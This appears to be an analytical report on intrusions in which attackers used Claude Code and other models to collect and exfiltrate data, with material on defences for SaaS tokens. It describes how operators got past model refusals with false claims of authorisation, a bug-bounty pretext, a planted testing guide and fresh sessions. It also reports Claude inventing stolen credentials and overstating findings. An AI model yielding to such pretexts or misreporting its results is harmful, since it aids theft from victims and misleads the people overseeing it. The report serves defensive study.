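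The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. This is a fair objection to calling the campaign autonomous, but the group only had to build the framework once and could then use it against every target.

Klein thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude. Graham gave the same number, with one person managing the work, and called it a preliminary estimate. The database example shows how Claude could greatly reduce the number of people needed. An operator who spends 20 minutes on each two-hour extraction could supervise six at once, and one who spends 5 minutes on each six-hour extraction could in theory supervise 72. Checking Claude's work for mistakes would reduce both numbers.

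Anthropic's public summary first stated that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. That rate is much faster than a person can type but ordinary for software.

### Invented findings

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Graham said limited the operation's effectiveness. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

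A false password is easier to catch than some other errors because it fails at the next login, and a framework could test for that automatically. It is more serious for a spy if Claude mistakenly sorts a valuable document as worthless, because an operator who reads only the summary will never learn that the document exists. Anthropic reports only cases where Claude exaggerated. It may have seen no other kind of error, but omissions are also much harder to see in a provider's logs. Current models are much better than those of 2025, so an attacker today would probably have fewer fabrications to check.

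### The dispute over the November report

Security researchers mostly objected to the report's lack of technical evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files, which intrusion reports usually include so that other organisations can look for them in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detected by existing tools. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

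Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing answers part of the complaint, since some defenders could act on the information, but it does not help organisations outside those agreements, and the public still cannot check the account.

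Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked for details more useful than a list of addresses. It was unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done as well, how often people had to intervene, and how reliable the results were. These questions matter particularly for collection because scripts have copied database tables for decades, and the new part is sorting the data. Anthropic published no example of a sorted result or any measure of the sorting's accuracy.

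Others doubted the story itself. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. His argument is weaker now because Google and several governments have since warned about highly automated intrusions, so it is no longer surprising that an agent could do this work. But those warnings don't show whether an agent did so in September 2025 to the extent that Anthropic describes.

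Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, when they had their own private models. Saade suggested that they wanted attention and to send Washington a message. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group used Claude because it was better than anything available in China. His explanation seems more likely, given how much trouble the group took to hide. But Graham was also using the case to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic supports and that would hold back its Chinese competitors.

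The evidence for Chinese sponsorship is partly circumstantial. The operators worked office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese holidays, and the targets matched known Chinese interests. Anthropic also cites unpublished technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its traffic.

### What later publications added

MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK, its public catalogue, in spring 2026. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that the entry has two sources, both written by Anthropic, so the entry does not independently confirm the campaign. In *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, the data file behind the entry, every technique cites only Anthropic's November report. By contrast, the same update added an attack on Polish energy companies that MITRE supports with reports from Poland's national response team and outside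 security firms.

MITRE's entry still helps defenders because it translates Anthropic's narrative into standard categories, including automated collection and theft from databases. Defenders can use these to compare the campaign with older ones and look up ways to detect each step. MITRE is slightly more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, and calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

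Anthropic returned to the case in June 2026 in its study of a year of misuse. Guru and colleagues write that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and packed stolen data into archives, a technique that MITRE's entry does not include.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) counted 30 techniques for GTG-1002, about as many as for dozens of actors that Anthropic considers medium-risk, yet gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. It explains that ATT&CK has no identifier for an agent that links the steps of an attack and decides what to do next. That point is reasonable, since a list of techniques looks the same whether ten people or one person with an agent carried them out. The score is less convincing as evidence of how dangerous the group was, because Anthropic devised the scale and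 holds the data.

Graham's testimony carries some extra weight because it was under oath, but it too comes from Anthropic. Graham did not identify the victims, referring only to foreign governments and global companies, while a member of the committee spoke of an attack on American organisations. A statement from a victim, or from a partner that had matched the private indicators to its own logs, would do more to settle the dispute than another report from Anthropic.

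Defenders do not have to wait for the details of this campaign to be settled. Murray concludes in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that AI-enabled attacks will continue regardless, and that it would be foolish to assume they will stay at their current level.

### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal, designated GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data for blackmail. The thefts potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Like the spies, the criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester. The standing instruction file that Claude Code read at the start of its work contained this claim, along with preferred methods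 and priorities for choosing targets.

The criminal had Claude sort the stolen data by how much money it could bring in. Claude extracted thousands of personal records, including medical and financial ones, and analysed each victim's finances to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes cited exact financial figures, employee numbers and regulations the victim might have broken. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or extorting the individuals named in it.

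This sorting saved the criminal a lot of work. Someone who steals hundreds of gigabytes from a company in an unfamiliar industry may not know which files would hurt the company most, and finding out could take longer than the theft. Claude could read the accounts, the contracts and the salary list and suggest a threat based on each.

Anthropic's two reports differ somewhat on how independent Claude was. The August report describes it making strategic decisions, including which data to exfiltrate. The November report describes people closely directing that earlier operation and presents GTG-1002 as a clear escalation. Yet GTG-1002's operators kept the final decision about exfiltration. A spy agency has good reasons to review what it takes, whereas a blackmailer can tolerate a few poor choices as long as some victims pay. Lone attackers using an agent have since become more common, and Anthropic's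 *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes several who each sustained campaigns against multiple victims.

GTG-2002 threatened to publish the victims' files rather than encrypting their systems, as ransomware does. Backups, which help victims recover from encryption, offered no protection against this threat because the criminal already had a copy of the files.

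## AI that analysed and packaged data in two intrusions

Anthropic discovered both 2025 campaigns by monitoring its own service. Researchers learned of two later cases from conversations with AI models that the attackers had left accessible. The security company Gambit Security studied these conversations and published reports in April and August 2026. In the first case, an intruder used Claude Code to run commands inside Mexican government networks and a second model to write reports on the servers there. In the second, a suspected ransomware criminal asked Claude Code which of a company's databases mattered most, then had it prepare two database copies for removal.

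### The Mexican government intrusion

Gambit counts nine victims between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments. *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), the security company SOCRadar's summary of the April report, dates the preparations to November. When the attacks began, the attacker already had a project with prewritten prompts and a list of approved command patterns, which probably kept Claude Code from stopping for permission at every step.

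Over 34 sessions, the attacker entered 1,088 prompts and Claude Code ran 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. Gambit attributes around 75% of the remote command execution to Claude Code. The attacker averaged about 120 prompts per victim, whereas GTG-1002's operators reportedly made four to six major decisions per campaign. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a prompt is usually much smaller than a major decision, but they suggest that the attacker guided the agent closely from one small task to the next.

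Claude refused at first. The attacker described the work as part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report security flaws, and then had Claude Code save a long guide to security testing that would influence later sessions. About 40 minutes after the initial refusal, the attacker was running code on a live tax authority server.

The attacker also asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems. According to Thomson Reuters, the attacker later used Claude to try to obtain the private keys used for Mexico's electronic signature, along with tax and national identity numbers. A stolen key can do more harm than a stolen record, because whoever holds it may be able to sign documents in its owner's name.

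### How reports on servers guided the search

The attacker gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the narrower job of writing structured reports on breached servers. A custom program collected technical data from each server, including its running processes, open network ports, settings, credentials and the keys it used to log in to other machines, and sent this data to GPT-4.1. The model produced 2,597 reports covering 305 of the tax authority's servers, or about 8.5 per server.

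Such reports could guide the attacker's next step. Suppose the program harvests data from a web server whose settings contain the address and password of a database. The report would describe what the web server does, list the password and mark the database as worth accessing. The attacker would pass the report to Claude Code, which would log in to the database server, and the program would then harvest data from that machine too. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (February 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms, saying that the attackers analysed data as they went, which helped them control more systems and take more data.

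One person could hardly have read all 2,597 reports during the campaign, which lasted seven or eight weeks. At ten minutes per report, the reading would have taken about 430 hours, or nearly eleven 40-hour weeks.

GPT-4.1 apparently called no tools and took no steps of its own, so it was part of a fixed program rather than an agent. The attacker or Claude Code acted on GPT-4.1's output. OpenAI had released the model in April 2025, so it was not new. Summarising a server's settings is easy enough that an attacker today could probably do it with an open model on their own computer, where no AI company would see the data.

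SOCRadar's list of what GPT-4.1 read is mostly information about machines. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* is less specific and describes the model as helping to analyse the stolen data, which could suggest that it went through taxpayers' files. The reports helped the attacker find the records, but an ordinary script can copy millions of rows from a database.

### The claimed losses

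SOCRadar gives record counts for seven of the nine organisations.

| Organisation | Claimed loss |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owner records |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records |
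| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 vendor bid records |

The attacker compromised the account directory of the Tamaulipas state government and the email server of Mexico City's health department.

Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so the 195 million "identities" in Gambit's February post cannot all be living individuals. They may include companies, dead people and duplicates. The count of 220 million for the registry of a city with about nine million residents is even more surprising, unless the registry also held records from elsewhere. The February post gave the number of civil records as 295, presumably because it omitted the word "million", and Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of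 millions of Mexican government* repeated that figure.

The volume of data provides a rough check on what the records contained. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) gives the early estimate of 150 gigabytes. Divided among the roughly 490 million claimed records, that is around 300 bytes each, enough for a name, an address and a few identity numbers, but not for the "detailed tax records" that Gambit describes. If the 150 gigabytes were compressed, each record could have been several times longer.

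It is also unclear how many of the tax records the attacker copied. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* describes them as "accessed", while SOCRadar counts them as exfiltrated. The attacker had built a program inside the tax authority's systems that answered queries with current data from several government sources, and used it to forge convincing tax certificates. With such a program, an attacker can look up any taxpayer without first staging a copy of the database.

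OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes that Mexican authorities disputed the breach. Daily AI Bites' *THE INVISIBLE INVASION*, an alarmist account, reports that Jalisco denied any breach and that the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access. It suggests that Jalisco's denial may mean the state is bad at detecting attacks, which is possible, but by this reasoning no denial could count against Gambit's claim. The institute's statement may have been sincere, because an intruder who retrieves 13,800 records through a valid login can look like a busy employee.

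Anthropic told Bloomberg in February that it had banned the accounts involved. OpenAI said its models had refused requests that broke its rules. OpenAI's statement could be true even if GPT-4.1 wrote all 2,597 reports, because a request to summarise a server's settings looks like routine administration.

The Monterrey water utility lost far less than most of the other victims. The attacker tried several ways to move further into its network and largely failed. SOCRadar attributes this to better patching and maintenance, stricter handling of credentials and signed file-sharing traffic, none of which is specific to AI.

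### Ranking databases for a ransomware affiliate

The Gentlemen supplies ransomware to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in June that the group had become the second most active ransomware gang by number of victims and promised affiliates 90% of any ransom. An affiliate therefore has a strong incentive to find the data that a victim would pay most to keep private.

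Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* summarises Gambit's August report, which covers three unrelated attackers. One used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. Gambit linked this attacker to two earlier break-ins. The victims included an Australian energy utility, a financial company and a manufacturer. Gambit has only medium confidence that the attacker was working with The Gentlemen.

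Claude first helped the operator understand each network by identifying the domain controllers, which manage a company's user accounts, and the file and backup servers. Ransomware criminals look for backups because a victim that can restore its systems has less reason to pay. A backup server may also hold copies of much of the company's data.

The operator had Claude rank one victim's databases by importance, and Claude picked out the one in daily production use and the one that stored client documents. The operator could already reach the databases but needed help to judge their value. A script could have sorted them by size, but the largest database on a server is often a log or an old archive.

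In another intrusion, Claude stopped when it recognised that it was working on a live system whose owner had not clearly authorised the test. The operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission and repeated the request, and Claude complied. The new session did not contain the evidence that had led Claude to refuse the first time. A provider could compare the two sessions, as Anthropic did across accounts when it investigated GTG-1002.

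### Two compressed dumps

The operator next asked for copies. Claude ran the backup function of SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, on two servers and staged two compressed dumps (files holding a database's contents), presumably of the databases it had ranked highest. Claude copied one dump to the operator's machine and then deleted it from the victim's server. Help Net Security does not explain why the operator took only one.

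A backup is an efficient way to stage data because it includes every table, even those the intruder has never looked at. Row-level security does not filter a backup, and a cap on query results does not limit it because a backup returns no rows. An account with permission to make backups may not need permission to read the tables.

Compression matters because large databases take a long time to transfer. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 400-gigabyte database would take almost nine hours. Compressed to a quarter of its size, it would take a little over two, so an intruder could easily finish overnight.

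Help Net Security describes only the attacker's side of these events, but SQL Server's normal behaviour suggests what traces they likely left. The ranking would have left the fewest. SQL Server does not generally record who reads what unless an administrator has turned on auditing, so an intruder who looks through the databases may leave little more than a login record.

The dumps would have been much easier to find. SQL Server records the time, account and file location of each backup. A backup made by an unfamiliar account, in an unusual folder and outside the normal schedule would stand out to anyone who compared these records with that schedule. The server's free disk space would also have fallen suddenly. An unplanned full backup can also disrupt the company's backup routine, because later partial backups may depend on a file that the intruder has removed.

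Copying the dump would have shown up in network records as a large outgoing transfer from a server that normally makes few. Encrypting the connection hides the contents but not the amount of data. Deleting the file afterwards frees the disk space but leaves the entry in the backup history, which then refers to a file that no longer exists. An intruder with full control of the server could also erase that history, so the company needs a copy of its logs on another machine.

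SQL Server can encrypt a whole database on disk, which also encrypts its backups. The stolen dump would then be useless on another server without the right certificate. This protection fails if the intruder can also copy the certificate, which an administrator's account on the same server often allows.

Claude's activity exposed descriptions of the reconnaissance and labels that could reveal the attack. At the Australian utility, it tried to change the firewall settings and failed, so it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded it again. After that, the firewall became unreachable. Such an outage may alert an engineer who would otherwise have noticed nothing, although the engineer might easily mistake it for a faulty update.

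SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026), which gives advice based on Gambit's report, recommends watching for automated searches for backup systems and for rapid sequences of commands that keep changing slightly. Watching for backup searches seems more useful, because few people have a reason to search for every backup server. Companies' own administrators now use coding agents, which also run many commands quickly and correct them as they go.

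### What recovered chat logs can establish

A backup started by an agent looks much the same in a server's history as one started by a person. Chat logs show who asked for it and why. They can also show events that left no trace on the victim's systems, such as the question about which databases mattered or the request that Claude refused.

This is why AI's role in an attack so often becomes known by accident. A report by the security company Check Point, cited by Defense One (2026), found that the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victim's tools, usually revealed the model's role. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes the Mexican case as better documented than GTG-1002 because researchers recovered a forensic record.

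AI use is much harder to identify without the attackers' conversations with a model. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated an April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation, where the attackers struggled to collect password files. They ran a series of numbered scripts, one of which checked that they could write to the collection folder. Unit 42 considered this trial and error consistent with help from a language model, and it also found a web interface for AI models on the attackers' server. These clues make AI use likely, but a person who kept making mistakes could also have produced the numbered scripts. The evidence doesn't show what the attackers asked for or whether a model chose the files.

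Chat logs are weaker evidence of what an attacker took. Claude told GTG-1002's operators that it had obtained working credentials when it had not, and a log would record such a claim along with the true ones. Tool call results are more reliable than the model's own summaries. The model is less likely to have invented a server's reply that a transfer finished, logged along with the size of the file.

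*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) acknowledges the problem and explains how Gambit assessed a later campaign. The strongest evidence was stolen data on the attacker's server and malicious code that researchers could still find on victims' websites. Where it had neither, Gambit relied on the AI's claims and logged server responses, because the claims it could check had proved accurate. This is sensible, but the claims that are easy to check may not be typical. The record was also incomplete, because 57 of the 105 attack projects from one six-day period had been deleted.

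Outside sources may confirm fewer breaches than an attacker's logs suggest. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* describes another Gambit investigation, based on six weeks of session logs from a ransomware operation called Aurora. The logs recorded an agent at work inside ten organisations, while Reuters put the number of confirmed breaches at seven or more. The other three may well have been real, but the logs alone did not prove it.

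Gambit also changed its account of the Mexican intrusion, blaming a small group in February and a single operator by April. Such corrections are normal during an investigation, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the first version. Gambit also argued in the February post that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the attack impossible, and that organisations should prioritise quick recovery. That conclusion suits a company that promotes resilience. Monterrey's experience suggests that prevention still limits the damage, and quick recovery does little for people whose medical records have already been stolen.

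SOCRadar notes that the April report includes indicators of compromise, which Anthropic did not publish for GTG-1002. The claims about how the attacker used AI would be better supported if Anthropic or OpenAI publicly confirmed that its account records match Gambit's timeline. The loss figures need different evidence, such as an independent check of a sample of the data or a published investigation by one of the agencies.

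SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), published in October, gives the August case some indirect support. It describes AI-driven intrusions by affiliates of The Gentlemen and another group, INC. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers, which held the AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of the groups' encryption software. The discovery makes it more plausible that an affiliate of The Gentlemen would use Claude Code as Gambit describes, but it does not confirm that the operator Gambit studied was an affiliate. Both companies' findings are also biased towards attackers who failed to secure their own servers, and more careful attackers may use AI quite differently.

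## Bulk collection through software interfaces

The intruders in Gambit's investigations mostly copied data from their victims' own servers. Many companies, however, keep customer records with an outside provider of software as a service (SaaS) and connect other programs to those records. An attacker who steals the access one of those programs has can collect the records with ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who used AI to reach hundreds of companies, and in one case thousands, through their software suppliers. A year earlier, thieves stole the access held by Drift, an AI chat product, and apparently did not need an agent to exploit it.

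### How one program reads another's records

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. A person can view a list of customers by scrolling through a web page, while a program can request the same list through an API and receive it in a form it can store immediately. The program includes an access token with each request, and the service checks the token to decide what the program may read.

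Companies often set up these connections with OAuth, a standard that lets an employee connect a program without giving it a password. The employee signs in and approves the permissions the program requests (its scopes). The service then issues an access token and often a refresh token, which the program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) point out that many such programs run with no person present, so asking somebody to log in again is not always practical.

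By default, a service usually accepts a token from anyone who presents it. A thief with a copy therefore needs no password, and two-factor login does not stop the thief because the employee already completed it when approving the connection.

### Why a bulk export looks ordinary

Businesses routinely export records in bulk. A backup program may copy everything each night, and a marketing program may copy every contact. Salesforce has a separate API for large transfers. A program submits a query as a job and downloads the results after Salesforce prepares them.

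Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) covers a year of thefts from Salesforce customers and other users of online software. The attackers worked through approved apps and trusted accounts, so their activity often looked like legitimate use and triggered no unusual-login alerts. Some phoned employees, posed as IT support and persuaded them to approve a fake version of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving records in bulk. The resulting thefts would have looked like normal exports in the logs.

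The differences are in details such as the network address, the types of record and the amount of data, which a company can notice only if it logs them. Microsoft's improved detection relies on Salesforce's event monitoring, which is a paid extra.

### Two thefts from software providers

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic banned several groups of operators that it suspects were affiliates, and it describes how they attacked two unnamed SaaS providers to steal their customers' data.

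In one theft, the operators extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. They also copied its session store, which tracks logged-in users. The copy contained over 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD, Microsoft's corporate login service, from more than 40 corporate tenants (organisations' separate areas within a shared service). According to Anthropic, this took about 34 hours and AI agents did nearly all the work.

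Copying the tokens was probably only a small part of the 34 hours. Even at 10 kilobytes per set, 2,100 sets would total only 21 megabytes, which takes seconds to download. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the dump as the end of the breach, which fits this reading.

The tokens could be more damaging than the provider's own data because some might give access to a customer's email and files at Microsoft. Others, depending on their scopes, might only confirm a user's name and address. The 40 tenants were therefore exposed, but the attackers did not necessarily enter them.

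In the other theft, the attacker exploited a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an outsider's code run in another user's browser as if it were part of the website. The attacker then gained higher privileges and took data from thousands of the provider's customers. Claude helped the attacker find and understand the developer and login APIs, create and convert privileged tokens, and build tools to export data in bulk and collect it across tenants.

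Anthropic describes Claude as helping in this case, whereas agents did nearly all the work in the theft from 200 customers. Yet this attacker reached many more organisations than that theft did. Once an export tool works for one customer, an ordinary loop can repeat it for the rest, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how independently the AI worked.

AI probably saved the most time at the start, when operators had to work out how to use each provider's API. Every provider organises its records and logins differently, and a programmer may need days to learn an unfamiliar API. A model can read the documentation, try a request and correct it from the error message. Anthropic observed that operators often left such details to the AI and may not have understood the systems. One breach of a business software company went from first access to bulk theft in hours.

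The evidence for both cases comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own service, and nobody outside can check it against the victims' records.

### Where the stolen data went

Anthropic lists six ways the affiliates moved data out: consumer cloud storage, a private storage device, Telegram bots, staging areas inside victims' own cloud accounts, the channels they used to control their malware, and direct API downloads. It does not link either theft from a SaaS provider to a particular method, so the staging location of that data is unknown.

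Staging data in the victim's cloud account leaves a new folder or large file that a defender can find, but an attacker who downloads the records directly may first combine them on their own computer.

The affiliates later sorted stolen files by victim, ran copies of stolen databases on their own servers, and used Telegram to store and sell data. They put more than a terabyte of data from a third victim, a technology provider, on a public website. The data included millions of payment card records. Anthropic calls this staging too, but the data had already left the victim, and the purpose was to press for a ransom.

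### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' Salesforce accounts and other software. An investigation by the security firm Mandiant, summarised in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

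*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the exports from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025). The attacker wanted the access that customers had given the chatbot, and did not have to trick the chatbot or even talk to it. A script could use that access as easily as an agent could.

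One victim, the network company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. On 12 August the attacker logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Over the next two days they examined the layout of the support cases, counted accounts and contacts, and looked up the limits on API use. They returned on the 16th to count the cases. On the 17th they switched to a new network address, started a bulk job and took the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the job 24 seconds later.

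Salesforce, a service Cloudflare trusted, prepared the results for download and held them for a few minutes. This was the closest the theft came to staging. The attacker deleted the job, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

An agent could have explored the account much faster. The software names in the logs suggest ordinary Python scripts, although a model could have helped write them.

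The attacker mainly wanted more credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to cloud services. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen ticket text, where customers could paste them when asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote tools to search for these secrets. A company could run a similar search on every new ticket and remove any secrets before anyone could steal them.

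Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 23 August, six days after the export, Cloudflare learned that it was a victim.

Google calls this attacker UNC6395. Martin (2025), in *Salesforce Customers Targeted in New Data Hacks Through Salesloft Drift*, notes that this is a different designation from ShinyHunters. Microsoft lists the theft among campaigns that used methods commonly associated with ShinyHunters, but shared methods do not prove that the same people were responsible.

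Attackers have since repeated the approach with other suppliers. In autumn 2025, they used connections held by Gainsight, which makes customer management software. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot Third-Party SaaS Integration* describes how attackers stole tokens from Anodot that gave access to customers' data at Snowflake, a database provider. In June 2026, attackers entered the market research service Klue with an old, unused test credential, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026).

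### Narrow scopes and short lifetimes

A narrow scope limits what a thief can read with a stolen token. A chatbot that passes visitors' details to sales staff probably does not need the text of every past support case. The Salesforce tool in Zenity's Copilot Studio test was too broad in a similar way.

Scopes alone can be too coarse, since Salesforce's general API scope, for example, lets a program read whatever the connected user can read. A customer must therefore also restrict that user, as it would restrict an agent's database account. Cloudflare advises against giving vendors administrator accounts. Microsoft recommends looking for apps unused for 90 days or more, because companies often connect an app for a single task and forget to remove it.

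Short token lifetimes work best when tokens would otherwise be left in place for a long time. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets developers had left in them. An attacker used an AI service key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A one-day expiry would have ended that use much sooner.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend that access tokens last at most one hour, but that would still have left ample time for the Cloudflare export. A thief who also has the refresh token can get another access token. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* therefore requires its software partners to replace the refresh token each time they use it. Once the real program uses a token, the thief's copy stops working. If the thief uses it first, the program's next attempt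 fails, which may alert its developer. Replacing tokens helps less if the thief can still access the storage where the program keeps its new ones.

Salesforce partners must also let refresh tokens expire after 30 days without use. This removes forgotten connections, but a thief can keep a token alive by using it once a month. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* introduced a similar rule for its online shopping platform in 2026 but exempted existing apps, which are the most likely to have forgotten tokens.

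### Binding a token to a network or device

The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the attacker tried to use Okta's stolen token. The attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the connection only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing the breach.

Drift's genuine traffic came from a known list of IP addresses, so other customers could also have restricted its Salesforce access to those addresses. CyberScoop reports that many companies do not set such restrictions because the work is manual, often laborious, and requires information from every vendor. Okta adds that many SaaS products do not offer the setting.

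A token can also be tied to a particular program. The program proves its identity with a secret key whenever it presents the token, so a copied token is useless without the key. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes two standards for this, mutual TLS and DPoP.

Salesforce now requires partners to list the IP addresses from which their apps may use refresh tokens. It checks the address when an app requests a new access token, so a thief might still be able to use a stolen access token from another address until it expires. Partners had until 11 May 2026 to comply, but the electronic signature company Docusign (2026) was still rolling out the changes in early August.

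Binding is much weaker if the attacker controls the supplier's own servers, because requests from there come from an approved address and the attacker may have access to the right key. The Drift attacker had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have got past Okta's restriction by sending the requests from there. Okta argues that with controls of this kind, attackers need more resources and defenders gain time.

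### Export limits and separation between customers

Salesforce already limited API use, and the attacker looked up those limits in Cloudflare's account, but they were high enough to allow the theft. A tighter cap, set somewhat above what each program normally reads, would slow bulk copying, as a row limit on a support agent would. Such a cap would not work for a backup program, which has to read everything, so binding its token matters more.

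An alert about a large export may arrive too late. In the Cloudflare case, the data was gone within four minutes of the export job starting. An alert about the earlier exploration would have been more useful, because the first login came more than four and a half days before the export. A chatbot seldom has a reason to count every account or look up API limits, especially from an unfamiliar address.

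Only the supplier can separate its customers from one another. The Drift attacker obtained tokens for many customers from one cloud environment, and the session store in Anthropic's case held tokens from more than 40 tenants. A supplier could encrypt each customer's tokens with a different key and give the software that serves one customer only that customer's key. Some part of the system must still manage all the keys, but that part can be a small service, which is easier to guard than the whole product.

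Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend similar separation for signing keys, which a service uses to show that its tokens are genuine. If each key is valid for only one customer, a thief who steals it cannot forge tokens for the others. Anthropic found that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates searched stolen databases for signing keys. They also created new credentials in victims' accounts so they could get back in after the victims replaced the old ones. A company that revokes a stolen token therefore also has to look for credentials the thief created while the token worked.

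## How often attackers use AI to collect data

Many of the thefts described so far became public only because an attacker was careless or an AI company noticed something, so the number of known cases is a poor measure of how common such thefts are. The largest published dataset comes from Anthropic. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their figures show fairly well what these users wanted from Claude, but are a much less reliable guide to how often attackers steal data with AI's help.

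### How Anthropic built the dataset

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts that year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify. They summarised each account's activity and matched the methods used to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

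An observation is probably one technique counted once per account, since the average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. If so, someone who asked once for help copying files counts the same as someone who asked every day for a month.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which measures how concerning the case is rather than whether the attack would succeed. The score is the sum of three components: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so one zero makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who built working malware still gets a substantial score even if investigators know of no victim.

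### Collection, archiving and exfiltration

About 465 accounts, or 55.9%, used Claude for the technique that ATT&CK calls Data from Local System. Only developing attack tools and disguising files or code were more common. Exfiltration made up 2.8% of observations, which isn't directly comparable with the 55.9% because that figure is a share of accounts. If each account counts once, taking local data made up about 3.4% of observations, close to the share for exfiltration.

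The 2.8% is about 390 observations, which came from at most 47% of the accounts. The true share of accounts is probably lower, since some must have used several exfiltration techniques. ATT&CK's structure also affects the comparison. It has fewer than a dozen main techniques for exfiltration and dozens for avoiding detection, so there would be more observations of detection avoidance even if attackers asked for help with both equally often.

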